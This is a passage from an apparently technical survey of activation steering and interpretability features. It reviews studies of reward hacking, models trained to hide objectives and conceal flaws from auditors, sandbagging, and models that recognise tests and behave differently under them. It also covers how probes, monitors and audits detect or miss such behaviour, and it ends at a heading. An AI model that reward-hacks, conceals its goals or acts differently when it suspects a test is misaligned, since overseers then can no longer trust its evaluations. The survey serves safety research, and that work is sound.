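Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but accuracy was 20 points lower on the smaller model and 13.5 points lower on the larger one. These accuracy figures overstate the advantage of prompting. On the 70B model, the request in the prompt did not reduce accuracy, as expected given that it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. A more detailed prompt, like those in AxBench, would have been a better baseline.

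The averages also combine very different cases. Answers to academic questions are already formal, and the plain condition scored 4.9 for professional behaviour without any steering. The damage was greatest for emotional, creative and "educational" styles. The 8B model got 24.7% of questions right with Auto Steer set to "educational", which is about what guessing would give, and 60.8% with it set to "concise".

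Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting errors, because the researchers counted any response without a proper answer tag as wrong. They also tested only Goodfire's default strength, so the study is a good test of Auto Steer as users would have found it, but it does not show that weaker feature steering would do as much harm.

### How far a model can be steered

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how much contrastive activation addition can change a model's behaviour if the user accepts a small loss of accuracy. It covers four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in each model, making 56 cases.

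For each behaviour, Raj computed directions from one set of questions and chose the layer on another. The strength α came from a rule with a fixed budget ε for lost accuracy:

choose the α with the largest change in behaviour for which C(α) ≥ −ε

Raj measured the change in accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, and set C(α) to the lowest of the three lower confidence bounds. Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 change the behaviour by 5, 12 and 20 points, and C is −0.8, −2.6 and −6 points. If the largest acceptable loss in C is 1 point, the best choice is a strength of 0.5. If it is 3 or 5 points, the best choice is a strength of 1. The behaviour–capability frontier is the largest behaviour change achievable at each limit on the loss.

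Raj then froze every setting and tested it on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and all three accuracy tests stayed within the budget.

| Accuracy budget | Cases where any steering was allowed (of 56) | Cases that survived the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

At the 1-point budget, the behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, but accuracy held up in only 9. Steering did not necessarily reduce accuracy in the other 15, because each accuracy test had at most 1,500 questions, which can be too few to show that a loss is under one point. For example, if steering changed the correctness of 10% of answers, half for better and half for worse, the true loss would be zero, but the confidence interval for the change in accuracy would still extend more than a point below zero.

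The choice of direction clearly mattered. On new questions, steering changed the probability of the matching answer by an average of 12 points. The effect almost disappeared with random directions of the same length, and with directions computed after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples. Raj also strengthened random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did, and these too had almost no effect on the target behaviour. This control is the most convincing, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

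Other abilities declined even within the budget. At the 3-point budget, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell by 10 points on average, though with only 64 problems the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

The effects on multiple-choice answers also did not always carry over to ordinary writing. A judge model scored free answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

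| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusal, and steering in either direction increased hallucination. In 12 of 288 comparisons, all on Llama 3.1, at least one answer never ended, and Raj excluded these comparisons from the scores.

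### Steering the output language

Language is a useful test case because software can identify the language of a model's output without a judge model. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 sentences translated into six languages to look for features that were more active in one language than in the other five. They then asked two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English sentences, left the target language out of the prompt, and steered toward it with a single feature.

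Across the three models and five target languages, an average of 93% of the steered outputs were in the right language, compared with 97% when the prompt named the language. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 12 with steering and 32 with prompting. That is a drop of almost two-thirds, though the abstract describes steering as slightly worse than prompting. The steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly and then added nonsense, so cutting the output off after one sentence might recover much of the score.

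Steering did better when the model had to read a passage and a question in English and answer in another language:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers in the target language: prompting / steering / both | Correct answers in the target language: prompting / steering / both |
|---|---|---|
| German | 36% / 38% / 84% | 27% / 27% / 60% |
| Spanish | 29% / 80% / 95% | 18% / 44% / 64% |
| Chinese | 20% / 82% / 96% | 13% / 46% / 55% |

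Here the combination worked much better than either method alone, which is a point in favour of steering. However, the base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt had less influence than it would on a chat model. Zwirner and colleagues also tried three features per language and reported the best one on the same 100 questions, which makes the steering results look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

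### Side effects on safety behaviour

Adding a direction to a model's activations also shifts them along any direction that overlaps with it, so steering a model to be more formal may also make it refuse more or fewer requests.

Yang and colleagues found signs of such overlap even at low strengths. Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. This suggests that the gains depended on the direction and that not just any small disturbance would produce them. Earlier studies they cite found changes in social bias, refusals and how easily a hostile prompt gets past a model's safety training.

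The angle between two steering directions is a poor guide to how steering one behaviour affects another. Raj steered with each of seven behaviours and measured the other six. The cosine similarity of two directions correlated at only 0.29 with the resulting change. When Raj ignored the signs, similarity was almost unrelated to the size of the change. After steering, a user therefore has to measure safety behaviour directly, even if the purpose was only to make the model funnier.

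A test of refusal steering needs both harmful and harmless requests, with a separate score for each. If steering raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points on both, the model gets better at refusing harmful requests and equally worse at answering harmless ones. An equally weighted average of the two scores, like the one Yang and colleagues use for their overall result, would show no change.

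### A replication on Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's basic Claude 3 Sonnet results on Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope dictionaries. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying the feature changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

The researchers found no single layer or steering strength that suited every feature. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering in late layers often did little. A steering coefficient of 2 was enough for the coffee feature, but they used 10 for a feature about sadness and 15 for one about lists.

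Some labels also had errors that only became clear with new texts. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on "exposure" in the photographic sense, and one labelled "Morocco" was active on other words containing "mor".

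These are selected examples, so they don't show how often features fail. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on the method for safety. Their argument is reasonable for a feature someone plans to deploy, but it doesn't justify rejecting features that pass a proper test. In the coffin case, the feature's effect matched what activated it, but its label was wrong.

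### What successful steering shows about causes

If a steering direction outperforms random directions of equal size, the experiment shows that changing the activations in this way can change the output. It does not show that the model normally uses the direction for that purpose, or that its label is correct.

Many directions can have the same effect. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first number in an activation. Adding (2, 0) and adding (2, 5) will then produce identical outputs, although the vectors are 68 degrees apart. Similarly, Braun and colleagues computed nearly perpendicular vectors for the same behaviour in real models, and the vectors worked about equally well.

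Steering may push the model towards an answer without changing the information it works from. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5, and an edit is meant to change it to 8. If the edit changes the stored total, the model will answer 10 when the next instruction is "add 2" and 7 when it is "subtract 1". A vector that merely promotes the token "10" will produce 10 in both cases.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the activation at a written state so that it encoded a different state, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the main model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they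 also changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit did change what the model computed from.

Ordinary steering gave a different result. The researchers showed a Qwen model examples of verbs and their past tenses, and a Llama model examples of English words and their Spanish translations, but shuffled the answers so that the examples were wrong. A steering vector computed from correct examples could restore the right behaviour. To find out how, they compared it with the activations that the models produce when the examples are correct. They measured each change by how much more likely it made the right answer, with copying the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later layer as 100%:

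| Change to the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the same vector at the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add other directions of the same length as the steering vector | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

Copying the model's own activation at that layer had almost no effect, which suggests that the steering vector did not work by recreating that activation. The steering vectors worked only because they were so large, 77 times the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, three other directions, computed from activations or from a different task, worked slightly better than the intended one, and only the random direction was much weaker. A test with a random direction as its only control would not have shown that other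 directions worked as well as the intended one.

Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and changed only the last token. The models may hold the relevant information at several tokens or build it up over several layers. So the results do not rule out that steering sometimes changes what a model computes from, but they do show that a changed answer is not enough to establish that it did.

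Researchers can also use the test with a changed follow-up on other features. If an edit makes a model treat Dallas as a city in California and name Sacramento as the state capital, the researcher can ask for the state's postal abbreviation instead. An answer of "CA" would suggest that the edit changed which state the model places Dallas in, while "Sacramento" would suggest that it only made that word more likely.

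## Using features to evaluate a model for safety

A safety evaluator can use a model's activations to catch bad behaviour as it happens, but a plain probe or a check of the output may be a simpler way to catch it. Activations can also help the evaluator find behaviour that nobody has reported, although simply talking to the model may reveal it. Finally, the evaluator can steer the activations to stop the model from treating a test differently from ordinary use. Making the test more realistic is simpler and may make steering unnecessary.

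### Reward-hacking monitors

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding agent might find the answers to hidden tests and return them instead of writing a working program. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined this in three large open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three agent benchmarks, between 50% and 96% of the models' attempts contained reward hacking. This broad category includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution against instructions. Counting only tampering with the grader would presumably give lower rates.

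The researchers computed a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples, then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated the resulting direction. One passage described computer makers who design processors to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-conversion program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire also trained probes that caught hacks missed by a language model reading the written reasoning. These probes worked well beyond their training data.

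The passages are good evidence that the direction isn't specific to code. They also suggest how a monitor could fail, because both only describe cheating. An agent working honestly might activate the same direction when it reads a bug report about a gamed benchmark. A test of the monitor should therefore include honest attempts at tasks that involve this kind of text.

As with tests of feature labels, a monitor can do well on a benchmark made up mostly of positive cases and still raise mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic, if hacks are rare there. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts. If only one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, the monitor raises about 22 false alarms for every hack it catches.

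The main advantage of a probe is that it needs little computation. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read and very expensive to run through a judge model. A linear probe adds only a dot product to activations that the model computes anyway. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the saving on a different task, detecting prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. Their linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no added computation. They also found that probes work well as a first stage of screening. In the example with one hack per 1,000 attempts, a judge model would have to read only the 21 or so attempts that the probe flagged, instead of all 1,000.

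Sometimes checking the output is enough. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic problems whose automatic checker had a deliberate bug. Probes detected the resulting hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks such as string matching. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare on subtle ones. Probes are most useful when nobody can specify in advance what a hack will look like.

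### Dictionary features against plain probes

Goodfire's monitors are probes trained for one purpose. An evaluator with a dictionary can instead use its existing features as detectors. *Qwen-Scope* does this for toxic text in 13 languages, using Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each language, the researchers took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and scored every feature:

score = share of toxic texts that activate it − share of clean texts that activate it

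A feature that is active on 1,400 of the toxic texts and 60 of the clean ones scores 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67. The classifier keeps the few highest-scoring features in a layer and calls a new text toxic if any of them is active on any token. On 1,000 new English texts, half of them toxic, the classifier reached an F1 above 0.90 using the best layer of each model. Features chosen on English texts also worked in many other languages, especially in the larger model.

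The rule is easy to inspect because every alarm can be traced to a particular feature and token. It is also crude, because any activation above zero counts. A long text therefore has more chances to raise a false alarm than a short one, and each extra feature can add more false alarms. The method also needs 4,000 labelled texts per language. The same texts could be used to train a linear probe on the same layer, so a dictionary has to outperform that probe.

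Google DeepMind's interpretability team published such a comparison in March 2025. Probes built on SAE features were worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, particularly on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. One would expect this if the dictionary discards information that a probe could use. The team gave SAE research a lower priority and later in 2025 adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now starts from a concrete safety problem, tries simple methods first, and judges more complicated methods by whether they do better. The team continued some work on dictionaries, releasing Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

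*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* objects that this approach only postpones the need to understand the model. A probe trained on a few examples of deception may be easy to build, but someone still has to show that it will work on a model that is really trying to deceive. The objection applies equally to a dictionary feature labelled "deception". For a behaviour with many real examples, such as toxic text, researchers can use held-out data to check whether a probe or feature works, without any theory of the model. Deception by a capable model is harder to test for because nobody has a reliable set of real cases.

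### Audits of models with planted flaws

Real cases are scarce, so researchers make model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three of the teams found it.

An auditor who has the model from before and after finetuning can compare the two. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons to search for behaviours introduced by finetuning. They also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. An auditor who only talks to such a model can't tell whether it has lost the knowledge or just stopped expressing it. Activity in neurons that represent the subject would suggest that the model still has the knowledge.

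Such comparisons may work better on model organisms than on a commercial model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, cite an experiment in which an agent compared activations before and after narrow finetuning. It identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. But narrow finetuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's activations. A flaw that developed gradually over months of varied training might not produce such a change.

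Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, have done better than SAEs in one demanding audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model from Anthropic's 2025 exercise, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It had been trained on documents describing a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the common cause of these habits, which was that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

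Agents with the autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found the habit identified as a known reward-model bias in the descriptions of the model's activations. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the model organism's own documents and failed with one trained on other text.

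Neither tool's training text included the fictional study, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the flawed model and so inherited whatever that model had learned about the study. This advantage over the SAE is fair, because an auditor of a real model could do the same. The choice of layer was critical, and the output of autoencoders trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable, because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it favours their tool.

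When the agent could search only the first-stage training text, which contained the fictional study, it often found the study almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. An auditor with the training data should probably start with a text search, but few users of open-weight models have that data.

An autoencoder's descriptions can also suggest a testable explanation for a model's behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the answer into English, and later found some. Those examples are stronger evidence for this explanation than the descriptions, which often contain false details.

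### AuditBench

These audits concern a single flawed model, while AuditBench has 56, which makes it the best available test of whether access to a model's internals helps auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or a habit of inventing citations. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using example conversations or documents describing it. They then taught each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained it on answers without a confession, and the harsher method, KTO, also penalised answers that contained one.

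The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
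|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
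| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools were SAE features, two kinds of steering, a readout of next-token predictions from a middle layer, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. On models given the milder anti-confession training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had been trained on documents, but made almost no difference if they had been trained on conversations. On models given the harsher training, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

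On average, an agent with an internal tool did no better than one that only conversed, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Steering towards honesty explains part of this poor average, since steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. The other four tools average roughly 38%, still far below the best prompting methods.

SAE features helped the agent identify one behaviour, but other tools helped more. The model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation and showed this only when asked about particular laws. On the version trained on documents, with the milder anti-confession training, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone. It succeeded in eight runs with features from Goodfire's dictionary, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded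 in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

The agents also failed to use good evidence. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the benchmark appeared, and a more capable one might narrow the gap.

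The set-up made the task difficult for SAEs. The tool showed features from 50 general prompts, so a feature tied to one rare situation was unlikely to become active. The dictionary also came from the original Llama model, which had not yet been trained to show the behaviours. The way the researchers made the models also helped the prompting tools. Raw text completion worked best on models trained on documents, where it may simply have reproduced similar documents. On models trained on conversations with the harsher anti-confession method, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

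### Recognising a test

An audit or benchmark can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained probes that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness rose predictably with size.

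According to work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, newer open-weight models also mention being tested more often in their written reasoning, which makes them look safer than they are. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate of these mentions between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

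Evaluators have tried to use steering to remove a model's recognition that it is being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained a probe on passages of reasoning that did or did not mention a test. They changed the weights of the 800 neurons most closely aligned with the probe. On a sample of HarmBench requests, mentions of being evaluated fell to zero in all three models, from 22.9% in QwQ-32B, 13.0% in Qwen3-32B and 7.1% in a DeepSeek model.

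The effect on behaviour was much less consistent. On HarmBench, steering did not significantly change how many harmful requests the models carried out. Steering Qwen3 away from awareness doubled the rate at which it carried out other harmful tasks with realistic details, but the other models responded differently.

The Qwen3 result could mean that awareness of being tested had been making the model cautious. But the probe's direction may contain some refusal as well as awareness, because Qwen3 carried out 14.5% of the requests behind the aware training passages and 46.1% of those behind the unaware ones. Subtracting refusal would make any model more compliant, whether or not it had recognised a test.

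### Different kinds of awareness

A model can also describe the purpose of a test in different ways. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests. The unsteered model refused 35% of the time when it did not mention a test, 43% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. They then steered with an existing vector, the average of 16 differences between system prompts describing a test and those describing ordinary use.

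| What the model thinks the user is testing | Unsteered | Steered away from awareness | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 28.9% | 18.7% | 57.0% |
| Safety | 43.9% | 37.7% | 19.4% |
| Both | 8.7% | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| Does not specify | 18.5% | 41.9% | 4.3% |

(Shares of the answers that mentioned a test.)

After steering away from awareness, a larger share of answers did not specify the purpose of the test. The unsteered model had refused in 77% of such answers. Reporting only how many mentions of a test steering removed would hide this change. Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge that steering changes which answers mention a test, which weakens the comparison because steering may have removed some kinds of remark without altering the rest.

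The researchers also inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that had not mentioned it, to see whether this changed the outcome. The effect clearly depended on the kind of sentence, but the paper is inconsistent about how. Sentences about safety testing increased compliance according to the results section, but increased refusal according to the discussion.

### Showing that steering removed the recognition

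If a model mentions tests less often, that is only weak evidence that tests no longer affect its behavior, because it can act on a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use Python type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The gap in type hints between tests and ordinary use was still 7 points in one model and 65 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

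Evaluators can't use a model's remarks about being tested if it never makes them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), most of the unsteered models almost never made such remarks, so steering against them had almost nothing to remove. Steering in the opposite direction did produce remarks about testing, with a much larger effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 32-billion-parameter one.

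An evaluator therefore needs a second measure of recognition, which could be the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that steering Claude Opus 4.6 towards awareness raised mentions of testing in these descriptions, and steering away lowered them. This held on all six evaluations they tried, even where the model's own text never mentioned a test. The descriptions flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and Anthropic reports under 1% for ordinary Claude.ai conversations. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own remarks did. The descriptions are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model recognises a test.

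The behaviour itself needs a comparison with ordinary use. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in a test and 60% of matched requests that look like real ones, and an evaluator tries two steering vectors:

| | Refusals in the test | Refusals of matched ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 80% | 60% |
| Vector A | 60% | 60% |
| Vector B | 60% | 40% |

Both vectors lower the test result by 20 points. Vector A closes the gap between tests and ordinary use, as it should if it removed the model's recognition that it is being tested. Vector B makes the model less likely to refuse requests in general, so results obtained with it would not describe the model people use. This check is cleaner in model organisms like the ones with type hints, because the researchers know what causes the gap. A successful vector would reduce type hints in tests to their rate in ordinary use without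 changing that rate.

Control vectors are also necessary, and the evidence from them conflicts. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a Claude system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) in which random vectors had much smaller effects than the vector used to suppress awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a reproduction on a large open-weight model in which the effects of unrelated vectors matched those of the dedicated ones. As in the experiments by Shih and colleagues, random vectors alone are not enough, and the controls should include vectors for other concepts.

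*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* used controls to check how well a direction in Llama 3.1 8B distinguished test questions from ordinary ones. A prompt made the model sandbag, or deliberately answer below its ability. Every question appeared in test and ordinary versions with the same format, so the direction could not separate them just by detecting multiple-choice questions. At layer 24, the direction separated the two versions with an AUROC of about 0.99 on familiar wording but only 0.64 on new wording, no better than irrelevant features such as prompt length. At layer 12, it reached 0.90 on new wording.

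Steering at layer 12 changed accuracy by less than two points, an effect indistinguishable from that of 24 random directions. Steering at layer 24 moved accuracy 11 points the wrong way, but no more than random directions did. Someone who had tested only layer 24, without controls, might have reported a large effect on sandbagging. The layer 12 result is less conclusive than it looks, because the steering was so weak that it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts.

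Before steering, an evaluator can try to make the test more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness in open-weight models depended on whether the task was plausible, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated this awareness even in capable models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on each. Unlike steering, rewriting prompts also leaves the model unchanged, so the evaluator tests the model that people will use.

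### Finding redundant benchmarks

*Qwen-Scope* uses features to examine the tests instead of the model. The researchers run each question through the model, record which features are active at the last token, and treat the full set as a description of what the benchmark covers. If most questions activate the same features, a small sample of the questions may be enough to rank models. Their measure is

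redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

where N is the number of questions, F is the number of different features the whole benchmark activates, and c_n is the average share of those features that a random sample of n questions activates.

If three questions activate features {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, one question covers 0.67 of the three features on average, two cover 0.89 and three cover all of them, so the redundancy is (0.67 + 0.89 + 1) / 3 = 0.85. If the questions instead activate {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, the redundancy is (0.33 + 0.67 + 1) / 6 = 0.33.

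Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure of how well small samples preserved the ranking of 26 partly trained models. The direct measure requires running every model on every benchmark, so using this one instead could save a lot of computation.

The same sets of features show how far two benchmarks overlap. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of the features that MATH activates. The Qwen team's conclusion that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K is too strong, because MATH doesn't activate the other 37% of GSM8K's features, and shared features don't guarantee similar scores. Over 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity of models' scores, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability.

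The method needs more care with safety tests. Two sets of questions about explosives might activate nearly the same features even if one asks plainly and the other uses a trick that gets around the model's training. Features at the end of the prompt may not capture the difference in how the model responds. Dropping either set because they overlap could remove the only test the model fails. The method is safer for finding gaps than for removing tests. If a new test activates many features that the existing tests do not, it probably covers something they miss.

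### Active and inactive features

When a feature is active, an evaluator can conclude that the activation contains something the feature responds to. How likely this is to be the behaviour in question depends on how often the feature is active without that behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a hidden flaw, and a feature is active during the audits of 18 flawed models and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Then 18 of the 26 models with the active feature are flawed, which is enough to justify examining a model's outputs more closely but not to conclude that it is flawed.

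Only 2 of the 74 models in which the feature is inactive would be flawed, or about 3%, so an inactive feature would be reassuring. But if the feature is active for only 10 of the 20 flawed models, it is inactive in 82 models, and 10 of those are flawed. That is 12%, not much better than the 20% the evaluator started with. A feature can miss a flaw in many ways. The prompts may never bring out the behaviour, the dictionary may have no feature for it, or the relevant information may be in another layer, as it was for the autoencoders that yielded no mention of reward models.

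An evaluator can estimate the miss rate only on models with known flaws, and in AuditBench, how well the same tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained those flaws in. An inactive feature is therefore good evidence of safety only if the evaluator has reason to think a real flaw would resemble the planted ones.

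## Controlling behaviour in training and deployment

After an evaluator finds a fault in a model, a developer can correct it with features and steering directions, either while the model runs or during training. A written instruction is usually the first thing to try, because it did less damage than steering in most comparisons. Features are more useful for rare faults that instructions don't prevent. They can also supply a training signal that example answers lack.

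### Suppressing a stray language

Multilingual models sometimes slip into another language mid-answer. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the SAE features by their activation on that reply, found a strongly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it during generation. The reply then stayed in English.

They also measured the effect on a larger set of answers that had switched to Chinese. In all five models they tested, the encoder's score for the Chinese feature rose over the preceding tokens and peaked at the switch. Subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction at the token just before the switch consistently made switching less common, and larger multiples reduced it further. Subtracting an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect.

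This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the fault. But the researchers already knew where each switch would occur. A live service doesn't have that information, so it has to steer at every token or use a detector to choose the right ones. The early rise in the feature's score suggests that a detector could work.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Conditional steering multiplies the steering vector v by a gate g, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the current activation:

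new h = h + α × g(h) × v

In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) tested two existing gates. CAST compares the activation with a condition direction and steers at full strength if the match passes a threshold. DSAS uses a probe's output as g, so stronger signs of the unwanted behaviour lead to stronger steering.

Without steering, 6.5% of Gemma-3 4B's continuations of provocative prompts were toxic. CAST and DSAS, which both gate the steering, reduced this to 3.7% and 3.5% respectively. The average probability the model gave to correct MMLU answers fell only from 0.586 to 0.570 with CAST and 0.573 with DSAS. For the same reduction in toxicity, both methods damaged the model's predictions of Wikipedia text less than steering at every token.

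GAPS itself changes only the activation entries that reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text and whose current values look toxic. Suppose two entries average (2, 3) on toxic text and (0, 1) on non-toxic text, with equal spreads, so that v = (−2, −2). In the activation (1.5, 1.2), only the first entry is closer to its toxic average, so with α = 1 and the gate fully open, the result is (−0.5, 1.2).

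Adding GAPS to DSAS lowered Gemma's toxicity to 0.48% while keeping the loss of capability within a fixed limit. Removing ordinary concepts such as football or churches was harder. Combining CAST with GAPS reduced the concept score to about 49% of its unsteered value on Gemma and 61% on Qwen-3 1.7B.

MMLU questions and Wikipedia sentences are rarely toxic, so the capability tests mainly show that the gate stays closed when it should. A developer would also need to check the quality of answers generated while steering is active.

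### The cost of running it

Adding a vector takes almost no extra computation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B takes about 61 milliseconds per token without steering. Three steering methods stayed within about 1% of that, a difference small enough to be measurement noise, and memory use rose by 0.3 GB.

Running an SAE adds more overhead, but a method needs to run one only if it reads the feature's value, for example to clamp it. *Dr. No* (2026) uses gated SAE steering to make a model abstain from answering some questions about images. This added 1% to the running time and 0.5 GiB of memory. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured a slowdown of 5% to 51% in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens over repeated steps. The slowdown was greatest in a model that used only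 64 fast steps and ran SAEs at four layers.

The speed of steering can depend more on the software than on the arithmetic. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) builds steering into vLLM, a program for serving language models efficiently, and reports speeds 11 to 22 times those of earlier steering frameworks. The Llama timings cover one request at a time, so a company that processes many requests together would still have to measure its own speeds.

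### Training against a feature

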